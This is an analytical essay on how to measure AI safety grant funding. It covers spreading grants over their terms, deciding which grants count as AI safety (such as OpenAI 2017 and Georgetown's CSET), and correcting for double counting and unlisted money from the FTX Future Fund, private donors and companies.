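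Suppose Coefficient Giving made no grants in 2027. Commitments would drop from $1 billion to zero. If each grant were instead spread over a three-year term, the total would rise by 38%, to $478 million, because the 2026 grants would be in their first full year. It would then fall to $392 million in 2028 and $167 million in 2029. Anyone who watched only the spread series would see no sign of the funder's decision until 2028, and then only an 18% decline.

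Like payment data, the spread series is slow to show a change in a funder's plans but better at showing how long the field could keep paying its staff. In this example, funding lasts about two years before dropping sharply.

### Longer terms can look like growth

A funder can make its commitments jump without giving any recipient a larger yearly budget. It only has to promise more years at once.

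For example, a funder might support 30 organizations with one-year grants of $1 million each, committing $30 million a year. Over the next three years, it moves ten organizations a year to three-year grants. In the first year, it commits $30 million to the ten that switch and $20 million to the rest, for a total of $50 million. The total is $40 million in the second year, since the first ten need no new grants, and $30 million in the third. Commitments grow by 67% and then decline for two years, although every organization receives $1 million a year throughout. If the funder moved all 30 in the same year, commitments would triple to $90 million and then fall to zero for two years. A series that spreads each grant over its term would stay at $30 million a year in both cases.

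We can separate the two effects by treating commitments as the yearly sum that new grants provide multiplied by their average term. The growth factor for commitments is then the growth factor for the yearly sum times the growth factor for the term.

Epoch AI's grants show how large the second factor can be. Its general support from Coefficient Giving rose eightfold, from $8.5 million in April 2025 to $68 million in the autumn of 2026. Coefficient Giving made no other general grant to it in between, so the first one may have covered about 18 months. Over those months Epoch AI also received $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers and $600,000 for computing, which brings the total to about $7.9 million a year. The renewal provides about $22.7 million a year, 2.9 times as much, and the rest of the increase came from the longer term. Coefficient Giving similarly describes Epoch AI as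 "roughly tripling its capacity", but Epoch AI also has income from other donors and from consulting, so the close match may be partly luck.

Dividing each grant by its length in years would be useful for Coefficient Giving as a whole, because its commitments should grow about 2.8 times from 2025 to 2026, alongside a general rise in grant size. If the average term hypothetically rose from 18 months to 30 months, the yearly sums would grow only 1.7 times. The evidence on terms is mixed. CHAI had a five-year grant in 2016, so long grants are not new, and FAR.AI's events program got two-year grants in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI is a clear case of a longer term, but one large recipient is not enough to show that terms have lengthened across the portfolio.

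### Renewals, top-ups and mixed grants

Even when every row states a term, the terms can conflict. FAR.AI's events program, FAR.Futures, is a good example. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records $1.8 million over two years from April 2024. A year later, with half the term left, the program got $6.65 million over two more years, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. There are two ways to read this:

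- FAR.AI used both grants at once. The program had $0.9 million in its first year, $4.2 million in its second and $3.3 million in its third, so its funding fell by 21% at the end.
- FAR.AI had used up the first grant by the time the second arrived. The program had $1.8 million in its first year and $3.3 million in each of the next two, with no fall.

The total is $8.45 million either way. The page for the second grant says only that it "follows" the first. A funder may renew a grant a year early, at nearly four times the size, because the program is growing faster than planned. That makes the second reading a little more likely, but both are easy to calculate.

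When overlapping grants pay for different things, an analyst should add them together. According to Good Ventures, at the end of 2025 FAR.AI had not only its events program funding but also Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, worth $2.16 million over three years, and $1.7 million over three years for its coworking space in Berkeley. An analyst needs to check whether the old money had run out only if a grant was renewed for the same purpose.

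Top-ups are worse because they can be added to an existing row. An early version of one Open Philanthropy grant page describes $500,000 over two years for interns at CHAI, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The copy on Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists $1,050,000, still over two years, and notes that the amount changed in May 2025. If the two-year term is right, the yearly rate more than doubled, from $250,000 to $525,000. But if the extra money paid for two more years of internships, the rate rose only to $262,500. Spreading the new total from the original date would also assign some of the added money to months before Open Philanthropy had promised it.

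Some rows combine funding for two periods of different lengths. Open Philanthropy gave the same initiative $705,000 for one year of support for machine learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI, without stating the split. If the CHAI money is divided evenly over its two years, the first year's share could be anywhere from $352,500, if nearly all of the grant was for CHAI, to $705,000.

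### Filling in missing terms

Many rows don't include a grant's term. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the research organization RAND "to be spent at the discretion" of its president, and about $739,000 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research center. Neither row includes a term. In Longterm Wiki's copy, an early row for Redwood Research combines four general support grants totaling $9.42 million, without their terms or separate amounts.

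Other rows give the grant's term only in the text, as with FAR.AI's grant. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) has an empty field for the grant's period, but its notes describe $10 million "over three years". A script should search the text for phrases such as "over two years" before it treats a term as missing.

For the rows that remain, it makes sense to try the following sources in order and to record which one supplied each term:

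1. The recipient's own announcement, budget or fundraising plan.
2. The time until the next grant for the same purpose.
3. The funder's usual terms for that kind of grant.

How much of Epoch AI's April 2023 grant belongs to 2023 depends on the assumed start date and term. Epoch's donor list records $6,922,565 and no term. In its 2022 impact report, Epoch sought $6.07 million for two years starting in October 2023, with $2.64 million for the first year and $3.42 million for the second. If the grant answered that request, and Epoch used the extra money in the same proportions, about $0.75 million belongs to 2023. Spreading the grant evenly over two years from April puts $2.6 million in 2023. The next general grant came in April 2024, and using that gap as a one-year term puts $5.2 million in 2023, about seven times the smallest estimate.

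The fundraising plan is the best evidence because Epoch wrote down when it expected to need the money. The gap between grants is weaker evidence because a funder can add money long before the old grant runs out, as it probably did here. Epoch expected to spend 30% more in the second year than in the first, so splitting the grant evenly across years would introduce an error, but a modest one compared with getting the term or the start date wrong.

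When there is no better evidence of a grant's length, the funder's usual terms can be used to estimate it. *Request for Proposals*, a listing for Coefficient Giving's AI governance grants, gives a typical range of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years. This suggests a default of 18 months for small and medium policy grants. The typical maximum is therefore $4 million, so these terms are a poor guide to the $6 million RAND gift. Large grants usually need to be checked against the recipient's past spending. A grant three times the size of the recipient's spending in the previous year is unlikely to cover only one year.

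The analyst should then compute the whole series three times, setting the unknown terms to one year, to the median of the known terms, and to three years. Terms that the funder or recipient has stated stay fixed. For the RAND gift, the first twelve months would get $6 million with a one-year term and $2 million with a three-year term. Because shorter terms raise the total for the award year and lower it in the years that follow, the published range should run from the lowest to the highest result for each year separately. The analyst should also publish the share of the money that had a stated term, since a spread series with stated terms for 90% of the dollars deserves much more trust than one with stated terms for 40%.

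A few phone calls or emails to the largest recipients would narrow the range more than refining the defaults could. The September post gives no term for Resolution's $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Counting from July 2026, a one-year term would put $80 million of it in 2026, and a three-year term would put about $27 million there.

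## Which grants count as AI safety

Resolution exists to do alignment research, so its $160 million belongs in any total for AI safety. Many other grants are harder to place, for three reasons:

- A funder's label may cover more, or less, than an analyst means by AI safety.
- A recipient may do several kinds of work, and general support pays for all of them.
- A recipient's work may change after the award.

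An analyst can usually correct a bad label by reading what the grant was for. Reading doesn't help much with general support for an organization that does both safety and other work, because funders rarely record how the recipient divided the money, so the analyst has to estimate a range for the share spent on safety. When a recipient's work changes over time, each of its grants needs its own label, based on what the recipient was doing at the award date.

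### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit founded in 2015, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy categorized the grant under "potential risks from advanced AI", but its *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes the money as general support, so no part of it was reserved for safety. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant instead. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work.

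The case for counting Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI as AI safety rests on its purpose. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the work the money funded. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research and AI policy analysis. Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a huge scale, arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. On this reading, the grant paid for influence over how a leading developer handled safety.

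The argument against counting the OpenAI grant as AI safety funding is based on what the money paid for. Open Philanthropy itself said that most of OpenAI's work in 2017 was "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research". Counting money spent on making AI more capable would overstate how much safety research the field could afford.

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that OpenAI drew attention and money away from groups working directly on the safety of superintelligent AI, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records $3.75 million over three years, and its *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records about $2 million. OpenAI received more than five times as much as the two combined. But the Machine Intelligence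 Research Institute's grant was also a large increase on the $500,000 it received in 2016, so the sums alone don't show that OpenAI took money from anyone.

A grant's stated purpose and likely use are better tests for inclusion than whether it helped or hurt AI safety, because a second analyst can check them. Analysts would disagree about whether a grant helped or hurt, and their answers would change over time.

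An analyst could count only part of the $30 million, in proportion to OpenAI's safety staff. The outside tally estimated that 5 to 20 of roughly 1,270 employees worked on safety, which would put the countable portion between $0.1 million and $0.5 million. But those staff numbers date from years after the award, when OpenAI was a very different organization, and the calculation leaves out the value of the board seat.

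The funder's label also doesn't settle whether a grant counts as AI safety. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties are a good reason for an outside analyst to check the label, though they don't make it wrong.

The grant fits best in a broad series of funding that donors committed to reducing AI risk, and doesn't belong in a narrow series of funding for safety research.

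### The Georgetown grants

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The center would study how new technologies affect national and international security, starting with AI. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives this grant the same AI label as the OpenAI grant.

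Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, and thought their decisions could greatly affect how dangerous it became. It thought national security officials focused too much on having better technology than other countries, which doesn't prevent accidents and can make an arms race worse. Better advice to officials could therefore reduce the risk without any technical research. Anyone who counts AI governance as part of AI safety has a strong reason to include the grant.

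On the other hand, CSET covers more than preventing severe harm from AI. Its goals included tracking developments in key technologies and preparing people for policy jobs, and it could also cover technologies other than AI. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, an entry for a $275,000 grant in 2024, lists the future of work, military uses of AI, biotechnology and geopolitical competition among the center's subjects. Many people wouldn't count a study of AI and jobs as AI safety, though it is AI policy.

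Open Philanthropy itself worried that the center might do harm by leading to regulation too early. But doubts about a grant's effect shouldn't decide whether it counts as AI safety.

Two later general support grants were a little more specific, since both were "particularly" for the center's work on security and AI. Good Ventures lists $8 million in January 2021, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists another $38.92 million over three years. With the founding grant, this one think tank received $101.9 million under the AI label. It is reasonable to include all of this money in a broad series of AI safety funding and to exclude it from a series on technical research.

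### How two recipients change the curve

The outside tally included the OpenAI and Georgetown money, judging by an early version of its yearly figures that one of its readers reproduced. Those figures are almost certainly the tally's Open Philanthropy series, because they begin with $1,186,000 for 2015, exactly what Open Philanthropy gave to FLI's first program. The table shows these figures in millions of dollars, then subtracts the four grants to OpenAI and CSET.

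| Year | Early version of the tally | Without OpenAI and CSET |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 43.2 | 13.2 |
| 2018 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 2019 | 63.8 | 8.8 |
| 2020 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 2021 | 90.8 | 43.8 |

If the four grants are counted, giving rises almost fifteenfold from 2018 to 2019 and then only 42% from 2019 to 2021. Without them, it roughly doubles in 2019 and then grows fivefold by 2021. Spreading each grant over its term would flatten the spikes, but the analyst would still have to decide whether to include the money.

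From 2015 through 2021, the four grants account for $131.9 million of $229.5 million, or 57%. Misclassifying these four would change the total more than misclassifying every other grant in those years. The exact share is uncertain because the early figures add up to $379 million by 2023, while the tally's later all-time total is only $336 million. The tally's author probably changed the filter or the data in between.

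### AI safety money under other labels

The opposite error is to miss AI safety grants that a funder filed elsewhere, most often in Open Philanthropy's capacity-building program.

Grants to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, are one of the larger examples of funding that is only partly for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours* lists four grants from October 2023 to 2025, for general support and marketing, that total $15.95 million and are all labeled as capacity building. The charity has long covered many kinds of career, so some of the money had little to do with AI. Some should still count as AI safety funding, because Coefficient Giving now sends people who want to work on AI safety to the charity's job board and AI guides, but the records don't show how much.

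Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences — Existential Risk Programs (2023)* records a $205,000 grant for projects that encourage students to take up research on AI alignment, biological risks or climate change. Dividing it equally among the three would assign about $68,000 to AI, but the actual AI share could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything.

Grants for training programs don't always carry the AI label. Open Philanthropy used it for a $709,567 grant to extend MATS, a mentoring program for new alignment researchers, but not for its capacity-building grant to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator.

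Forecasting was a separate focus area at Open Philanthropy, so an analyst should also search there for grants to predict AI progress. Some forecasting work has the AI label, though. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University LLM Use Case Database* records $266,805 to collect and classify the ways people use large language models. The grant came from a call for projects that study or forecast the effects of such systems. Open Philanthropy also gave the AI label to a $246,564 policy fellowship at Georgetown on AI and cybersecurity. The label therefore leaves out training that most people would count and includes some projects that a strict definition would exclude.

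The largest group of grants that is hard to classify is now the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities fund, which supports both AI and other work. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* reports more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. The outside tally found $336 million for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, so counting the whole fund could more than double an all-time total.

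Newer grants are easier to sort than older ones. A 2021 call for outreach projects covered many subjects. According to the Depression Center's copy of a more recent call, *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk, Effective Altruism*, Coefficient Giving has replaced the 2021 call with two programs, one of them only for work on transformative AI. An analyst can now tell from the program alone that a training grant concerns AI. For a 2022 grant, they may find only the words "general support" and leave it out. Part of the apparent growth in AI fieldbuilding would then come from clearer grant descriptions.

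### Four attempts to sort the grants

Several people have tried to separate AI grants from the rest, with very different levels of effort.

The most careful classification covers SFF's 2025 round. The analyst looked at the websites of 89 organizations and assigned each to one or two cause areas. The low estimate for AI counted only organizations that the analyst was confident worked mainly or only on AI. The high estimate added the full amount for every organization with AI as one of two areas. The estimates for AI ranged from $28.2 million to $30.6 million of the $34.2 million total, with a midpoint of $29.4 million, or 86%. Biosecurity, the next largest area, got about $2.6 million.

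The range is narrow because it reflects only uncertainty about how much mixed organizations spend on AI. It doesn't account for uncertainty about what counts as AI work, which could include both a policy group that opposes a new data center and a lab that studies deception in AI models. The analyst, who worked alone, expected corrections to move any category by no more than a few percent. That is plausible for the cause areas but not for a strict definition of safety.

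Sorting by organization also works poorly for large recipients. Mila does many kinds of AI research, and the method used for the 2025 round would probably count all of its $4 million from SFF's Initiative Committee as AI. An organization's website can't show what a particular grant was for, so it can't establish whether the money paid for safety research.

Another analyst sorted Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in October 2024, mostly from their titles. The analyst first separated out policy, then divided the rest into areas such as interpretability (research on the inner workings of AI models), robustness and training. Of the $28 million total for 2024, 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks that measure what AI models can do. Excluding evaluations, giving had fallen by about 80% since 2022, which implies a drop from roughly $45 million to about $9 million.

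That finding depends on two choices, the first being how to treat a year that hadn't ended. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that two months remained and some approved grants weren't yet on the website, so the total wasn't comparable with 2022 or 2023. Even if the missing grants had doubled the $9 million, the fall would still have been about 60%.

The other choice is whether to count evaluations. The analyst worried that they would reveal dangerous abilities without preventing anyone from building dangerous systems. The staff member thought that evidence of what models can do, and how fast they are improving, could persuade people to pay for safeguards. Because both positions are reasonable, it makes sense to include evaluations in a safety total but show them separately, so that readers who disagree can subtract them.

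Coefficient Giving later reported $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, six times the analyst's $28 million. If it committed that money evenly through the year and published each grant four months later, about $84 million would have been public at the end of October. Late publication would then explain $84 million of the $140 million gap. The other $56 million would come from differences in which grants were counted, especially the capacity-building grants, which the analyst's filter missed, as another commenter pointed out.

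The outside tally estimated that about two-thirds of the $6.67 million the LTFF granted in 2023, or about $4.3 million, went to AI safety. It put the fund's total since 2017 at about $20 million, half of it for AI safety. Together, these figures imply that the AI share before 2023 was only about 43%. That share is only a guess, because the $20 million looks too low for a fund that paid out $12.16 million in the sixteen months to April 2023. A lower share before 2023 is plausible, though, because the fund also supported work on pandemics and other risks.

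Manifund used an AI model to assign most of the cause areas in Trace, a 2026 database that combines many funders' lists, and warns that they may be inaccurate. This lets a small team sort thousands of grants by one set of instructions, which volunteers are unlikely to do by hand. But when a row gives only a recipient's name and "general support," the model has little information to use and may classify the grant by what the organization is known for today.

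Even a model whose error rates never change can distort growth. Let *s* be the true share of money that goes to AI safety, *a* the part of that money that the model tags as something else, and *b* the part of the other money that it wrongly tags as AI safety. The measured share is

m = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b.

Suppose the tags miss 10% of AI safety money (*a*) and wrongly include 20% of other money (*b*), and the true AI safety share of funding rises from 40% to 85%. The measured share then rises from 48% to about 80%. With a constant total budget, AI safety money grew by 113%, but the tagged data would show growth of 66%. The tagged data overstates the early share because there was more non-AI-safety money to mislabel.

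An analyst can estimate the error rates *a* and *b* by checking a random sample by hand, and then calculate the true share with s = (m − b)/(1 − a − b). The sample should include grants from early and recent years, in case the error rates differ. Anyone who uses Trace should also save a dated copy, because a new model could change the tags on old grants even if no funder changed its records.

### When recipients change their work

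The SFF analyst considered only organizations' work from the past two years, because many earlier grantees had recently moved into AI. That was right for the 2025 round, but applying the same labels to older rounds would distort the trend.

Suppose a funder gives $1 million a year to each of ten organizations. In 2019 four of them work on AI safety, and by 2025 four more have switched to it from nuclear risk or general research. If each grant is labeled by what the organization did when the grant was awarded, AI safety funding doubles from $4 million to $8 million. If every grant is labeled by what the organization does in 2025, the total is $8 million in both years, which hides the growth.

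SFF's totals show how large this error could be. They rose 75% from 2021 to 2025, so applying the 2025 AI share of 86% to both years would make AI funding grow by 75% too. If the true share in 2021 was 60%, AI funding grew 2.5 times, from $12 million to about $30 million. Nobody has published a careful count for 2021, so the 60% is only for illustration. But the SFF analyst thought that earlier rounds gave more to areas such as nuclear risk and policy work unrelated to AI, which suggests that the 75% is too low.

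Using current labels can also lower the totals for early years. Dropping the 2017 OpenAI grant because of what OpenAI later became removes $30 million from the start of the series and makes later growth look faster. There is a good case for leaving that grant out of a narrow series, but it depends on what OpenAI was doing in 2017. Grants to organizations that have since closed may also be left out, because a coder who relies on live websites will find little about them.

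Funders also change their scope. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, will focus on technical AI safety, governance, fieldbuilding and forecasting. EA Funds says the new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear risk work only where it overlaps with AI, and expects subjects such as digital sentience to make up a small minority of grants. If the fund gave $6.67 million a year, as the LTFF did in 2023, and nearly all of it went to AI, its AI grants would total about half again as much as the LTFF's, with no increase in budget. AI safety funding would grow, but some of that growth would come at the expense of other causes.

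### A procedure that others can check

The analyst should write the inclusion rules before adding up any grants, since it is tempting to adjust a rule after seeing its effect on the chart. Two series are enough for most purposes. A narrow series could include only technical research on preventing severe harm from AI, and training for that research. A broad series could add AI governance and policy, studies of AI's progress and effects, general career programs that help people enter the field, and support for AI developers with a stated safety purpose.

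The SFF method of a minimum and a maximum works well for mixed recipients. The table applies these rules to seven Open Philanthropy grants, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Grant | Funder's label | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017 | AI | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| MATS extension | AI | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI, 2017 | AI | 0 | 30 |
| CSET, 2019 | AI | 0 | 55 |
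| Carnegie Mellon use-case database | AI | 0 | 0.27 |
| 80,000 Hours, October 2024 | Capacity building | 0 | 0 to 6.6 |
| EffiSciences, 2023 | Capacity building | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

The seven grants total about $4.5 million to $4.7 million in the narrow series and $89.7 million to $96.5 million in the broad one. This selection exaggerates the gap because the two contested grants were included deliberately. Still, a chart titled only "AI safety funding" could honestly use either set of numbers, so the title should state the definition.

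Two people should then code the grants independently. They should read the same saved text for each grant and shouldn't see the funder's label or each other's answers. They can report how often they agreed, but raw agreement looks better than it is when most grants fall in one category. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of grants on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 grants. They agree that 70 are AI safety and 18 are not, and each counts six that the other rejects, so they agree on 88% of the grants. Each counts 76% as AI safety, so they would agree by chance on about 64% (0.76² + 0.24²). Kappa is then 0.67, which is decent but leaves real disagreement about the rules.

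The coders should also report the share of money on which they agree. In the early tally's figures for 2019, disagreeing on only the Georgetown grant would reduce that share to 14%. If they can't settle a grant by discussion, they can leave it in the range between the minimum and the maximum.

The analyst should store each label with the award date and the text the coders used. A renewal needs a fresh label, even if the recipient's name and the grant's title are the same. CSET's 2021 grants, for example, mentioned AI more directly than the founding grant did. The analyst can correct an old label when new evidence shows what the money was for at the time, but should record the change. A recipient's later move into or out of AI isn't evidence of what an earlier grant was for.

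Classifying the grants takes less work than it seems, because a few of them account for most of the money. Coders can read everything available about the largest grants, including the recipients' plans, and classify the small ones from a sentence or two.

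## Adding the records together: double counting and missing money

After classifying the grants, an analyst can add the funders' lists into one total. *Double counting* means adding the same money twice because two funders list it, which makes the total too high. Money missing from all the lists makes the total too low. Double counting is easier to fix, but the missing money is usually much more than the double-counted money.

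### The subtraction rule

The rule is to add up all grants from the included funders, then subtract every grant that one included funder made to another. For a year *y*, the combined total is

N(y) = Σ G_f(y) − Σ R_fh(y),

where G_f(y) is everything funder *f* granted that year and R_fh(y) is what *f* gave to another included funder *h*. If Open Philanthropy gives a dollar to the LTFF, the LTFF passes it to Lightcone Commons, and Lightcone Commons grants it to a lab, the dollar appears in three lists and the rule removes two of the copies. If the analyst has left Lightcone Commons out, the LTFF's grant to it should stay in, because no other row records that money.

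The LTFF is the standard example of double counting. Open Philanthropy supplied 40% to 45% of its funding in 2022, depending on the source. The LTFF granted about $10 million that year, so adding its grants to Open Philanthropy's would count roughly $4 million twice. For this reason, McAleese's 2023 post *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, whose January 2025 update is the outside tally, leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF.

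The analyst could instead keep Open Philanthropy's grant and remove the LTFF grants it paid for. Both methods give the same total over several years but can put the money in different years. According to the tally, Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million in 2023, when the LTFF granted $6.67 million. The LTFF planned to grant $8.4 million in 2024. Suppose it did, and spent half of the $3.1 million in each year. Ignoring any other transfers, the two lists would add the following amounts to a combined chart, in millions of dollars.

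| Method | 2023 | 2024 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add both lists without correcting | 9.77 | 8.40 | 18.17 |
| Remove Open Philanthropy's grant to the LTFF | 6.67 | 8.40 | 15.07 |
| Remove the LTFF grants that it paid for | 8.22 | 6.85 | 15.07 |

Giving rises 26% if the analyst removes the upstream grant but falls 17% if they remove the downstream ones. The delay is realistic because, according to a comment on *EA Funds organisational update*, the news that donors had filled Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match for the LTFF came on 21 December 2023, so the LTFF can't have granted much of the last matching money before the year ended. Some upstream grants also cover more than one year. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists $7,783,000 over two years for regranting by the LTFF and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund.

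### Which copy to remove

When a fund mostly passes money on, it is usually better to remove the grant to the fund than the grants the fund makes, because the remaining rows then show who finally got the money and when. Removing the fund's own grants would require knowing, for example, which Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grants Open Philanthropy paid for, and nobody can tell once its money is pooled with small donors' gifts.

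But the method relies on the regranter's list being complete, and the LTFF's isn't. Manifund counted 700 LTFF grants worth $30.6 million in the public database, against 823 worth $35.5 million in EA Funds' own payout chart. Removing the upstream grants and relying on the database therefore misses about 14% of what the LTFF gave away. It also drops the regranter's own operating expenses. In August 2023, *EA Funds organisational update* reported that Open Philanthropy had covered the program's entire operating budget over the past year. That money paid for grantmaking, not research, so a narrow series should leave it out anyway.

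Analysts can also easily subtract money that was never in the total. Open Philanthropy filed its $3,150,000 for EA Funds and a later award of $5,026,513 under capacity building. Filtering the list on the old AI label excludes both, so subtracting them would make the total too low.

The recorded size of the transfer can also be wrong. The $3,150,000 award is close enough to the tally's $3.1 million for 2023 that they may be the same money. If so, less than $3.1 million reached the LTFF, because the award also paid for running costs and for grants by the Infrastructure Fund.

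For BlueDot Impact, unlike the LTFF, it is better to keep Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million row and remove the BlueDot grants that it funded. BlueDot mainly does training and had made $9.15 million in grants by November 2026, so doing the reverse would erase at least $16 million, much of which presumably pays for courses and staff. BlueDot's chief executive said it has raised $71 million in total, of which the $25.6 million is 36%. If each donor funded BlueDot's grants in proportion to what it gave, about $3.3 million of the grant money came from that award. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to $9.15 million, and Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot further support when it handed over its career-transition program.

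### Other chains

Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 grant for FLI's 2015 program is the earliest case in the four lists of one funder regranting another's money. Adding it to FLI's awards counts that money twice, giving about $8.4 million for a program that awarded $7.2 million.

SFF and the LTFF form another pair. The LTFF's managers wrote in EA Funds' payout report *May 2021* (2021) that they had applied to SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million to help fill a funding gap. SFF's list for the second half of 2021 includes $1,417,000 for the LTFF, presumably as a result. That is about what the LTFF spent on grants in all of 2020, $1.4 million. Money also moved in both directions between FLI and SFF, as the SFF rows for 2019 to 2024 show.

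Newer regranters add more steps between donors and recipients. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors, made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform. Manifund estimates that AISTOF gave $15 million that year and counts about $5.9 million in grants on its own platform. These add up to $20.9 million, or about $19.2 million after subtracting the $1.75 million counted twice. Manifund has also run its own regranting program every year since 2023, giving chosen individuals a budget to make grants from. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four of these people gave the research group Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023. A list of large funders would miss that grant unless it included the donors who supplied the regranting budgets.

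Some philanthropic money passes through government agencies. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese's 2023 post lists $10 million of this under "other sources" for 2023. If Open Philanthropy's list includes its contribution, adding that list to McAleese's figure counts up to $5 million twice.

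Double counting is harder to correct for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The backers haven't published how much each contributed, so an analyst who counts both the project and several of its backers can't tell how much to subtract. The only safe choice is to count the pool once and note that the backers' totals may overlap with it.

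Claims about money that an organization "moved" or helped others raise need the same care. Halcyon Futures, which starts new AI safety organizations, reports $500 million in follow-on funding for the groups it launched. That money doesn't belong in a sum of grants because it came from other donors and investors, some of whom may publish their own lists.

### The FTX Future Fund

The largest gap in the four lists for any early year is probably the FTX Future Fund's 2022 grants. The fund opened that February, and McAleese used an archived copy of its grant list to estimate that it gave about $32 million to AI safety by August. That included $5 million for the research company Ought and $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematician's work on alignment theory.

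FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Many recipients had to return donations received after 11 August, so McAleese counted nothing after 1 August. The cutoff is sensible, but the $32 million could still overstate payments, because the fund may not have paid every grant it listed. It could also understate commitments, because it leaves out everything the fund promised in its last three months. A chart of commitments should include those promises in 2022 and mark them as cancelled, while a chart of payments should leave them out.

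Including the Future Fund makes the drop in giving from 2022 to 2023 much steeper. McAleese's figures for 2022 are $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $7 million from SFF and about $5 million from the LTFF, for a total of about $85 million. The updated tally for 2023 has $46 million, $30 million and $4.3 million from the same three funders, or about $80 million, a drop of about 6%. Adding the Future Fund raises the 2022 total to $117 million and the drop to 31%, so charts built only from the surviving funders' lists leave out most of it.

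*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that expected funding fell by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year after the collapse. That figure covers all causes aimed at the long-term future, not only AI. It also measures hoped-for grants that were never committed, so it helps explain why organizations changed their plans in 2023 but doesn't belong on the chart.

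### Private donors and advisers

Wealthy individuals often give directly to an organization, and only the recipient announces the gift. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin gave it $4 million, which together is about as much as SFF organized that year. The tally includes some such gifts in its "Other" category but leaves out Buterin's $665 million to FLI. Smaller private grants leave almost no public record. The LTFF's managers referred two grants worth $120,000 to private funders in early 2021, and these would appear in the LTFF's report but not in its list.

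Donor advisers handle larger sums. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, designs giving strategies for rich donors and recommends grants for them to fund. It directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 total, and at one point aimed to move $200 million in 2026. Longview was left out of the tally because it was a smaller funder and much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. Those reasons were fair at the time but would be poor ones for 2025, when Longview's total was nearly twice SFF's.

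Several other funders publish little:

- Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, publishes no totals on its own site. A job posting from August 2026 gives more than $60 million raised that year.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. By November it hadn't published a list of them.
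- Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, announced about $10 million for 27 projects in 2025. It later added 21 more without giving a total.

General foundations also make a few relevant grants under other labels. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for international meetings of scientists on AI risk. The foundation files the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 one under democracy and rights, so a search for AI safety by cause area would miss both.

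Using announcements to fill these gaps can overstate funding. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund, the money seems not to have been given, and the figure has disappeared from the fund's website.

### Company and government spending

AI companies pay for safety research mostly through salaries and computing, so this spending doesn't appear in grant databases. McAleese estimated it by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover office space, computing and other costs. His total was $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The team sizes were guesses, such as 10 to 40 people at Anthropic. He thought the total was probably too low because companies spend more on computing than nonprofits do.

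Adding academic research, individual donors and pledged givers brought his total for other sources to about $45 million in 2023. That is more than half of the $80 million from the three main funders, and more than ten times what Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF that year. Leaving out other sources is therefore a much larger error than counting Open Philanthropy's money to the LTFF twice.

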